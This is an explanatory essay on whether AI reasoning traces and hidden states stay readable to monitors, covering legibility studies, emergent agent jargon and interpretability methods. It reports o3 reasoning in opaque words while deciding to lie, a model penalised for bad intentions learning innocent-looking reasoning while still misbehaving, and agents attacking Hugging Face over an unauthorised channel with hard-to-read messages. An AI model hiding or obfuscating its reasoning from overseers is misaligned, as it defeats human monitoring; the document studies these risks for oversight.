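Jose gave 14 models the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond and graded the legibility of their traces, with higher grades for less legible text. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six Claude models from Anthropic. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1. To see how legibility changed over the course of a trace, Jose split it into chunks of about 5,000 characters and graded each one separately. A chunk graded 3 contained some condensed wording. Chunks graded above 5 were difficult to monitor, though even the worst still contained relevant words.

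One R1 trace about a chemical reaction began by restating the question in plain English. Later, the name "Sibelius" replaced part of a chemical's name. At the end, the model gave its answer, 2, among unrelated words and fragments that look like several languages.

R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote illegible reasoning traces followed by coherent final answers. The Claude models' traces were more legible. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretrained base with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced illegible text, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. R1 wrote illegible traces even though it was trained with the language-consistency reward, which suggests that the reward did not solve the wider problem of illegibility.

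Legibility usually declined later in a trace. It was also lower on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for trace length. A monitor would therefore have the most trouble with the problems where a model most needs written reasoning. The evidence on model size is less clear. Jose reports that larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, but has also described size as mostly uncorrelated with legibility across the reasoning models.

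To test whether the illegible parts mattered, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the first chunk graded 6 or higher and made the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose has also described this as a 36% increase in incorrect answers, and the two figures agree if accuracy dropped from about 68% to about 32%. The removed part of the trace therefore helped the model answer correctly.

Along with the odd words, though, the cut removed everything after that point, including any later legible passages, the forward passes used to write them, and often, presumably, the conclusion. Cutting a readable trace halfway through would lower accuracy too, so a fairer comparison would cut legible traces of similar length at the same points and measure how much less accuracy they lose. The interruption itself may also do some harm, as Jose acknowledges, because the model has to answer from a trace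 that stops where it would have continued.

Jose also made a measurement that did not involve the cut. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose compared the legibility of its traces with whether the answers were right. He compared only attempts at the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not affect the result. The less legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was 0.061, close to zero.

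Jose concludes that illegible reasoning may be useful to the model without being more effective than legible reasoning. If models had discovered a compressed language better than English, their illegible attempts should have succeeded more often. Jose therefore thinks an elaborate hidden code is unlikely, and favours the explanation that the words are leftovers that still help trigger useful computation. The Claude models' very strong performance with readable traces supports this. These models may also have had less reinforcement learning of this kind, since they gained less than the other models from reasoning at length.

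The near-zero correlation does not rule out a benefit from illegible writing. A model that gets stuck on a problem may write for longer, and longer traces become less legible. Illegible writing may therefore be more common in difficult attempts, and that difficulty could hide any benefit.

If Jose's explanation is right, developers could keep traces readable without making models much less capable. The small loss in ability from DeepSeek's reward also suggests this. But a reward for readable traces may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good without changing how it reaches its answers. *On Thinkish* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalized for expressing bad intentions in its trace learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

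### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a paper with OpenAI that contained traces from OpenAI's model o3. *On Thinkish* quotes the phrase "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from a trace in which the model was deciding to lie about scientific data. Nearly all the words are ordinary English, but an English speaker couldn't interpret them together as a sentence.

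Some of the vocabulary appears to have stable meanings. According to the essay, "watchers" apparently refers to human overseers, "fudge" to sabotage and "cunning" to getting round constraints. Others, such as "overshadows" and "illusions", seem to change meaning with the context, and some combinations cannot be interpreted at all. Jose points out that a monitor that has learned what "watchers" means could flag a passage for checking even if the rest of it were unreadable. This would help only with traces that contain a recognisable word.

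Compression explains "watchers" better than it explains "disclaim disclaim", because a single word for the model's overseers saves tokens, while repeating a word uses extra tokens. The repetition could be a leftover habit, give the model extra forward passes before the next step, or carry a meaning that nobody has worked out, and the text alone is consistent with all three.

The essay describes o3's reasoning as the least legible of the models it discusses, and that of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible, perhaps because OpenAI corrected the problem on purpose. It describes the traces of Anthropic's and Google's models as largely plain English. These are one writer's impressions, and readers outside the companies often see only selected traces or summaries. Both the essay and Jose's study cover models that newer ones have since replaced, so neither can show how legible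 a current model is. With GPT-6 Astra, the worry is less about odd words than about reasoning that may never be written down.

### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

Reasoning in ordinary words can also be hard to follow if a strong model leaves out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this by giving weaker models incomplete traces from stronger ones and having them finish the task. They call the benefit to the weaker model *transfer utility*. If a trace for the car problem stops after "210 / 1.75", a weak model can finish the division. If the trace stops after "each kilometre costs 1.75", the weak model has to work out for itself that the car drives for 210 minutes, and may fail.

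The researchers evaluated 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models on three tasks. The highest-performing models and the most efficient ones had the lowest transfer utility. Earlier measures of legibility rewarded conciseness, so an efficient model could score well by leaving things out.

Transfer utility also helped predict whether a weak monitor could verify a trace, at least for multi-step mathematical and logical problems. The relation was weaker for reasoning that relies mainly on facts. This matters for oversight because a developer may want a small, cheap model to check a large one. The finding suggests that the gap between the two models can make a trace less useful to the checker, even if every word has its usual meaning.

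This result is not in itself evidence of language drift, because a strong model may skip a step that it can do within one forward pass, just as a mathematician writes fewer lines than a student. The comparison covers models that differ in developer, training data and size, so it does not show that improving a given model makes its traces harder to follow. Roytburg and colleagues found that correctness scores from open-source reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, did not track transfer utility. Training with such scores would therefore do little to protect transfer utility.

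### Shorthand among Emergence's agents

In September 2026 the New York company Emergence reported odd wording in a different setting. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight simulated worlds, each with ten agents, that ran for up to 16 days. Seven used a single model and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, access to real news and a shared set of rules. SmarterArticles adds that they stored memories, earned an internal currency and had reputations to protect.

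Human reviewers soon had trouble following the agents' messages. The share of messages they could not understand peaked at about 55% in the world that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, 50% with GPT-5.5 and over 40% with Claude Opus 4.8. It reached 20% with DeepSeek v4 Pro and stayed mostly below 5% with Qwen and Mistral models. The Grok world died out on the fourth day.

Researchers interpreted some of the new terms. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean the verified absence of a signal, which the agents treated as evidence. They used the term 863 times. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed world, "cold read" meant an independent check to settle a dispute and appeared 1,472 times. The researchers could not interpret other expressions, such as "mouthless action-change".

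Unlike a chain of thought, these messages were addressed to other agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, stresses that nobody instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent introduced a term, others adopted it, and soon they used it without explanation. Baronchelli studies how conventions form and has found the same process in simple models, human groups and populations of language models. The agents could pick up a new term from one another's messages, without the reinforcement learning that changed R1-Zero's writing. The Emergence results therefore provide little evidence about how training changes a model's private reasoning.

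Some headlines went further, such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Whether that description is fair depends on whether the language is shared jargon or a private code. Outsiders can learn jargon because its terms keep some link to their ordinary meanings, and they can infer the rest from how the terms are used. A private code is unreadable without a key, because the ordinary meanings of its words don't help.

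By this standard, the terms that researchers interpreted are jargon. SmarterArticles quotes a Claude agent's remark about a paper "that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold" refers to a reviewer with no stake in the result, so the remark means that the paper improved with each of three independent reviews, though it sounds like nonsense to a reader who doesn't know the term. Expressions that nobody has interpreted could also be jargon, or they could be a private code or text with no settled meaning.

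The headline percentages do not separate these possibilities. Researchers could measure this better by giving new reviewers a glossary and some earlier messages, then counting how many later messages they still could not follow. A fresh copy of the same model, without the agents' memories, could take the same test. The messages' meaning would come largely from the model's training if the copy understood them at once, and from the group's history if it needed the earlier messages.

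Emergence's chief scientist, Satya Nitta, told the magazine Science that the company does not know exactly why the agents communicate in this way, but that there is clear evidence of them trying to be less transparent than it expected, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026). Opaque wording alone would not establish that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Messages that became harder to read when agents believed people were watching would be stronger evidence. The study has not gone through peer review, and according to SmarterArticles the company had not yet released the full transcripts on which the language claims depend.

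Agents have also used hard-to-read shorthand outside simulations. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel. Exame reports that the evaluation group METR later found some of these messages so compressed and jumbled that its investigators struggled to interpret them. Researchers may soon be able to study how such conventions form under controlled conditions, as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents.

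### Why observation cannot settle what odd words do

A trace shows which words a model wrote, but not which of them affected the answer. If "disclaim" often appears before correct answers, it may have helped, or the model may write it whenever it is about to finish. If it often appears before wrong answers, it may have contributed to the errors, or it may be more common on hard questions. Collecting more traces gives more precise estimates of these correlations but doesn't show which explanation is right.

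Researchers therefore have to change the trace and see how the answer changes. Deleting the odd words would remove computation along with any meaning they carry, as it did with the abstract strings. A better test is to replace an odd passage with a plain-language version, with meaningless filler of the same length, or with an odd passage from another problem. If filler worked as well as the original, the extra computation would be enough to explain the benefit. If the plain version preserved accuracy and filler did not, the passage probably carried content that English can express.

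A drop in accuracy with every replacement would be harder to interpret. The plain version might have missed something in the original, or the model might do worse with text it would not have written itself. Jose cites earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning lowered performance by about 3% to 4%, so even a faithful paraphrase can reduce performance. Writing the plain version is also difficult, because someone has to know what the odd passage means.

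## Attempts to read a code nobody specified

Nobody chose the meanings in an emergent code, so researchers can't ask speakers, consult a dictionary or compare two versions of the same text, as a translator of a human language can. They can only record when a symbol or hidden state occurs, see what the model does next, and change something to see whether the answer changes.

An abstract token such as F may also have one use in an algebra problem and another in a geometry problem. Its use can change during training, as in the maze study, so a glossary that was accurate halfway through may be wrong by the end. Even when a symbol has one fixed use, several translations can fit everything researchers have seen.

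### Several translations for one symbol

Suppose a model learns to add single-digit numbers and sometimes writes the symbol K before its answer. Of the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, K appears for exactly the 45 whose sum is 10 or more. One researcher translates K as "carry one" and another as "the answer has two digits". Both translations fit all 100 pairs, so researchers cannot tell which is right from single-digit problems alone.

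The problem 12 + 13 can distinguish the translation "two digits" from "carrying", because the answer, 25, has two digits but the addition involves no carrying. A third translation, "the sum is at least ten", makes the same prediction as "two digits" here. Distinguishing those two requires a problem such as 100 + 23, where the sum is at least ten but has three digits.

| Problem | "Carry one" predicts | "Two digits" predicts | "At least ten" predicts |
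|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | K | K | K |
| 17 + 15 | K | K | K |
| 12 + 13 | no K | K | K |
| 100 + 23 | no K | no K | K |

If K doesn't appear for 12 + 13, the model may never have learned to use it with larger numbers. The problem 17 + 15 checks for this, since K should appear there under all three translations.

Changing the trace can also leave a symbol's meaning unclear. A researcher could insert K into the trace for 3 + 4 and find that the model now answers 17. This would show that the model uses K when it writes its answer, but both "carry one" and "two digits" could explain the extra 1. To tell these translations apart, the researcher would need an experiment for which they predict different results.

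### Signalling games

Researchers first studied learned codes in small games whose inputs they fully controlled. In a *signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a sender sees a randomly selected state of the world and chooses a message. A receiver sees only the message and chooses an action. Both get a reward if the action suits the state. With n states, n messages and one right action for each state, there are n! codes that always succeed, which is 6 for three states and 3,628,800 for ten. All of these codes earn the same reward, so a researcher can't tell from the agents' success which one they use. But the researcher can find out by showing the sender every state and recording the message it sends.

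In an internal language for reasoning, one network is both sender and receiver, at different steps.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent had to find out two attributes of an object by exchanging symbols with an agent that could see it. When the agents had a large vocabulary, they did almost perfectly in training, but their symbols did not stand for separate attributes and the code worked badly for new objects. The agents developed something closer to words for individual attributes only after the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed the answering agent's memory.

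Even a simple code can refer to something a person would not expect. In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni studied agents that communicated about photographs of everyday objects. The agents developed closely matching internal representations of the photographs, but these did not capture what kind of object each one showed. The agents could even communicate successfully about images of random noise. A researcher who saw only the photographs and the agents' success might have translated a symbol as "dog" when it referred to some low-level visual pattern.

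*Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) reports another difference from human language. People tend to use short words for common things, but the agents in this study gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and the sender faced no penalty for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, frequent inputs got shorter messages. A learned code need not assign its symbols the way human languages do, which is another reason for caution about the uneven token frequencies in Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

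A symbol can also be informative without being used. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages correlate with what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. In some of the paper's simple games, agents sent messages that matched their own next actions, but the other agent ignored them. A translator could have written an accurate dictionary for these messages even though they had no effect. A reasoning trace could likewise be informative but unused, so the paper's recommendation to measure the effect of changing a message applies there too.

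Later work showed that some of these results depend on the set-up. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Baroni and colleagues found that agents could describe new combinations of attributes if the set of training inputs was large enough. This ability did not depend on how closely the code came to using one symbol per attribute, although codes that came closer were easier for new agents to learn. A code can therefore work well beyond its training examples and still be hard to translate symbol by symbol. In *LazImpa* (2020), Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux obtained efficient codes by penalising the sender for long messages and training the receiver to guess as early as possible.

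### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed a way to translate agents' learned messages without a bilingual text. A learned message and an English sentence count as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker sees. The agents played games in which they picked out colours or photographs of birds, or drove two cars that had to avoid each other. The candidate English translations came from people's messages and descriptions.

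Write β(z, c) for the listener's probabilities over what the speaker might be seeing, after message z in context c. The translation of z is the English sentence w with the smallest average divergence:

translation(z) = the w that minimises the average over c of KL(β(z, c), β(w, c))

KL is the divergence used earlier to measure the extra bits needed by a code fitted to the wrong frequencies. Suppose one of two birds is the target, and a learned message leads the listener to assign probability 0.9 to the left one. If "the blue one" leads the listener to assign it 0.88, the divergence is about 0.003 bits, and if "the small one" leads to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. "The blue one" is therefore the better translation in this context. The divergence is averaged over contexts because "the one on the left" might do just as well here but fail when the blue bird is on the right.

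The addition example shows a limit of this method. If a listener knows that both numbers have one digit, "carry one" and "the answer has two digits" produce identical beliefs about which pair the speaker sees. The divergence is zero for both, so the method cannot distinguish between them. It can find a translation that is right for the situations in the game, but it cannot guarantee that the translation holds outside them.

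The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* raises a different objection, that translation can hide deception. Suppose a user asks for secure code, and one hidden message means that the model will write it faithfully while another means that it will deceive the user. Both messages come from the same request, so a translator trained to recover the context would turn both into "Please write me secure code". Belief matching could in principle avoid this if the listener also had to guess the speaker's intention, but researchers would then need cases where they already knew a model's intention.

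Translation also requires English to have a suitable sentence. *Reflections on Neuralese* notes that words occupy only a few points in the space of possible hidden states, so a useful concept might have no short English equivalent. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for matching beliefs. They translated codes from image-description games using machine-translation methods that need no paired sentences, and found that codes were easier to translate when the images were more varied.

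### Decoding Coconut and CODI

A simpler method for language models that reason in hidden states is *vocabulary projection*, or the "logit lens". Researchers can take a state that the model would feed back to itself and convert it into word probabilities, as the model does when it writes. This gives a ranked list of words for each latent step.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied it to Coconut and CODI. They trained versions based on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent steps. The tasks were two similar sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, and a set of word problems, GSM8k-Aug.

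They first checked whether the models used the latent steps. They inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five steps and recorded whether the answer changed. On the two logic tasks, the answer almost never changed, even with no latent steps, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning to reach their final answers. Earlier papers had proposed that Coconut searches many logical paths in parallel during its latent steps. The model might still do something like this while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the latent steps to get its answers.

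Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in words or reason in hidden states, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the logic tasks, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately. So the advantage that earlier comparisons found for latent reasoning probably came from training on worked solutions.

On GSM8k-Aug, stopping the latent steps early did change the answers, so the researchers looked for meanings only there. Even on these problems, the four models with three modes gained little from latent reasoning. Compared with answering immediately, it scored 5.9 points higher in one model, within a point in two and 2.4 points lower in the fourth. Reasoning in words beat latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

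One problem asks how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the top-ranked words at three of the latent positions were 30, 40 and 70, in that order. The position before 30 had 3 and 10 among its top three candidates, and the position before 40 had 5 and 8.

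To check this on a large scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that starts from the final answer and works backwards through the top ten words at each position. It counts a solution as found if every number in it appears before the result that depends on it. Problems often have several valid solutions, and the program accepts any of them. For correctly answered problems, it found a complete solution 93% of the time in the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 65% to 71% of the time in the other three models.

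For these rates, the program could take numbers directly from the question. When it could not, the rate was 65% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 8% to 17% for the others, which mostly encoded the results of steps and not the numbers that went into them. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up 2% to 8% of the time, even when the program had five to choose from, so the top-ten lists were not broad enough to fit any solution at all.

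When the model answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In those cases, an incorrect line of reasoning was more strongly represented than the correct one. A reader who looked only for the expected steps could therefore find them and wrongly conclude that the model had followed them.

A second method, which did not need a known solution, took the top-ranked number at a latent position and looked for a calculation that could have produced it. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 6 in the question should change the decoded number to 60. Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such changes for each step. When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, they could verify a complete chain 93% of the time if at least one of the three changes had to have the predicted effect, and 67% of the time if all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage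 points lower when the model answered wrongly. It was also up to 49 points lower for the larger Llama version of Coconut than for the GPT-2 version, so the results do not show that larger models will be as easy to read.

This method used 460 problems in which all the numbers were different and each was a single token. It changed the question rather than the hidden state, so it can show that a decoded number follows the right input, but the final answer might depend on something else in the state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the models used the decoded chains.

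These codes may have been readable because both models learned them from written reasoning. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining would be less likely to produce states that resemble words.

Other researchers look for regularities in the hidden states without translating them. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treat each sequence of latent steps as a path and measure how far and in which direction it moves. They describe CODI as a stable system and Coconut as an unstable, expanding one. This shows that the paths are not random, but two problems could follow similar paths for different reasons. Duraipandian and colleagues also assume that both models hold several candidate lines of reasoning at once, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the latent steps were unnecessary on the logic tasks.

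### Natural language autoencoders

Vocabulary projection gives a list of single words, but a hidden state might represent something that takes a sentence to express. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained language models to write such sentences. They used two modules that both began as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives one hidden state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* produces an estimate of the hidden state from the description alone.

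If h is the original state, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt state, the training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report results as the fraction of variance explained. This is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average hidden state and 1 if it rebuilds every state exactly. They first trained both modules on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each hidden state, which gave about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions and raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8.

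A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Let π be any reversible way of scrambling text, such as replacing each word with another according to a fixed list. If the verbalizer scrambled its descriptions and the reconstructor unscrambled them, the error would be exactly the same:

‖h − AR(π⁻¹(π(z)))‖² = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The two modules could therefore describe "carry one" as "the answer has two digits", or as "banana", without lowering the reconstruction score. This is a signalling game, and the score does not determine which successful code the modules adopt. Any tendency to use ordinary English comes from the initial training on summaries and a penalty for moving too far from it. In early runs without that initial training, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score went up.

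Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and changing the order of their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the modules mostly did not rely on exact wording. This rules out many private codes but does not show that the descriptions are true, since a false statement keeps its content when translated.

False statements were common. On a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such a detail can still help the reconstructor because it indicates that the passage concerns Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as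 reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring positions.

These checks cover claims about the input text, which researchers can compare with the text itself. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects are harder to verify and may have a different error rate. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could use a hidden state to infer something that the original model never inferred. The researchers consider this the most worrying way a description could be unfaithful.

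The researchers therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the related rhymes to match, rebuilt hidden states from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's real state. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the real state with the one rebuilt from the new description had no effect on what Opus 4.6 wrote.

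The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did after a change in a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because the edit did not name the new answer. However, the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

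The method also needs hundreds of tokens to describe one hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An overseer could inspect selected states in a long chain of reasoning but might miss the important one.

### DiffusionGemma's intermediate guesses

Hidden states are easier to read when a model's design keeps them close to words. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole block of tokens instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines what passes from each round of revision to the next.

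The model begins with random tokens and revises them for up to 48 rounds, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a probability-weighted blend of word embeddings, as in *Latent Thought Credit*. If nobody can read these blends, the model's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, which writes in the ordinary way. The figure drops to 1.1 if people can read them, so almost all of the apparent loss of transparency depends on whether the blends are readable.

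To test this, the researchers restricted each blend to the few words to which the model gave a probability above 3%, and made the remaining probabilities equal. This removed any message in the choice of unlikely words. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, and keeping the eight most likely words also preserved its performance. This suggests the model did not need anything else in the blends for these tests.

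The words that remained were mostly early guesses at the final text. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the words above the 3% threshold matched or resembled a word in the final text at most ten positions away, even in the first rounds. The eight most likely words included many unrelated ones, especially in later rounds, when the model often gave its first choice a very high probability and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out hidden reasoning in those words. Resemblance to the final text is only a rough sign that a word is readable, because the model could use a familiar word for an unfamiliar purpose.

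Reading each intermediate guess still doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues call the ability to read each state *variable transparency* and the ability to reconstruct the process *algorithmic transparency*. They asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put its answer before its reasoning. In the fourth round, the leading answer was 9. The model then filled in the square roots of the two endpoints further down and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 itself doesn't count. Someone reading the finished text from left to right wouldn't know that the reasoning had changed the answer above it.

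In another test, the model continued a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but had to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a necessary step that did not appear in the final text, but anyone who had saved the intermediate rounds could easily read it.

Despite these cases, monitors that saw only the finished reasoning and answer did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. The comparison is imperfect because DiffusionGemma writes long responses as several blocks in order, so much of its reasoning still passed through finished text. Engels and colleagues also warn that their results depend on a design that pulls the blends towards word embeddings. A different design, or extensive training on rewards for answers, could make the same kind of state much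 harder to read.

### Replacing hidden states with words and roles

A list of words leaves out how they relate. "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" contain the same words, and a model that adds up one list of numbers per word would represent them identically. A *tensor product representation* avoids this by combining each word with its role before adding:

hidden state ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

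Here fᵢ is the list of numbers for a word, rᵢ is the list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Suppose "spy" is (1, 2), "poet" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Adding the two word lists gives (4, 3) for both sentences. With roles included, the first sentence becomes a grid with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the second becomes the same grid with the columns swapped. Multiplying either grid by (1, 0) gives the list for that sentence's subject.

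Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this formula on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. They fitted the formula to each network's hidden state, replaced that state with the formula's version, and ran the rest of the network. The network produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The formula explained about 94% of the variation in the hidden states, and the rest had almost no effect on the output.

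The fit was looser in large language models. Zhang and McCoy used sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "the actor will see the chef", and explained at least 60% of the variation in the models' state at the full stop. They chose the words and roles themselves, which is easy when every sentence has the same structure but much harder for a chain of reasoning whose parts nobody has identified.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applied the same idea in detail to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The study compared several proposals for which words and roles each hidden state contains. In the simplest, the state at "helped" in "The spy helped" holds only that word. In another, it also holds "The" and "spy", each with a label for its position. Other proposals used roles specific to the task, such as the parts of a calculation. The results supported the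 view that each state holds several pairs of words and roles, and that the roles correspond to the structure of the task.

The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's real states with ones computed from the formula while the model worked on arithmetic, logic, program code and grammar. According to The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*, the model's accuracy stayed close to normal, and the largest difference, in arithmetic, was 2.36%. The formula also handled combinations of words and roles that had not occurred in training, which it could not have done by merely memorising combinations.

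They then used the formula to change one part of a state. Techno-Science's *Researchers probe an AI’s brain and manipulate its response* gives the example of −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. The researchers replaced the internal 3 with an 8, and the model answered −34, the correct answer to −2 + 8 × −4, although the prompt still contained a 3. They tried 31 kinds of edit, including moving an adjective from one noun to another, and got the predicted answer 90.3% of the time on average. These edits were much more reliable than the rhyme edit, but a number in a short calculation is also much easier to target than a plan for a line of verse.

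Another result shows that the formula is an approximation. The researchers trained a separate model to recover the sentence from GPT-OSS's hidden state. The Insider reports that in one case this model was right 71% of the time with the real states and 96% of the time with the formula's versions of them, apparently because the formula had removed material that made the sentence harder to recover. GPT-OSS didn't need that material on these tasks, but on a different task it might contain an intermediate result.

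The experiments covered well-defined tasks where researchers could work out in advance what the model should represent. They did not cover long latent reasoning, where the useful roles may have no names.

### Tests for a translation

A translation can be perfectly legible and still be false, so grading its readability is not enough. It should also predict what happens in new cases, allow researchers to change the model's behaviour in the way the meaning implies, and agree with evidence from other methods. The methods for language models have so far met these requirements to different degrees:

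| Method | Prediction in new cases | Intervention on the hidden states | Agreement with other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of Coconut and CODI's latent steps | Decoded numbers often changed as expected when the question changed | None by Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Matched known solutions in most correct answers |
| Natural language autoencoders | Signs that the model suspected a test became rarer when prompts were more realistic | Rhyme edit worked about half the time | Broad agreement with features that a separate method extracted |
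| Restriction of DiffusionGemma to likely words | Early guesses usually resembled the final text | No loss of performance without the other words | Case studies used the same intermediate guesses |
| Word-and-role formula | Worked for unseen combinations | 90.3% average success over 31 kinds of edit | Four existing methods follow from the formula |

Suppose a researcher studying abstract strings for travel problems proposes that F means "rest stop". To test this, the researcher should choose new problems where rival translations make different predictions. If F might also mean "thirty minutes", a problem with a two-hour rest would distinguish the two meanings, as 12 + 13 did for K. The permutation and frequency tests on Abstract Chain-of-Thought can't test a translation this way, because neither involves a proposed meaning that could turn out to be wrong.

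A researcher could intervene on F by running the model on the car problem without the rest stop, copying the hidden state at F, and using it to replace the state at F in the original problem. If F carries the information about the rest, the answer should move from 120 km towards about 137 km. A nonsensical answer would suggest that the swap damaged the computation. As a control, the researcher could copy the state from a problem with the same rest stop but a different colour of car, which should leave the answer at 120 km. If neither swap changes the answer, F might still mean "rest stop", because later steps can read about the rest directly from the prompt.

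Zhang and McCoy show mathematically that four common ways of analysing hidden states all follow from the word-and-role formula. They constructed versions of each from the formula, and these worked about as well as the standard versions. This is good evidence for the formula in the cases they studied. But agreement between the four methods is less convincing than agreement between methods that could fail in different ways, because all four may miss information that a model stores in some other form.

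Evidence from outside the hidden states avoids this problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

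## Measuring how much reasoning could go unread

Decoding methods need a finished model. A developer still choosing an architecture can instead use opaque serial depth, which measures how much reasoning a model could do between one readable step and the next. This measure depends on the model's design, not its traces, so it gives an upper limit on hidden serial reasoning rather than the amount that takes place.

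### The longest path between readable steps

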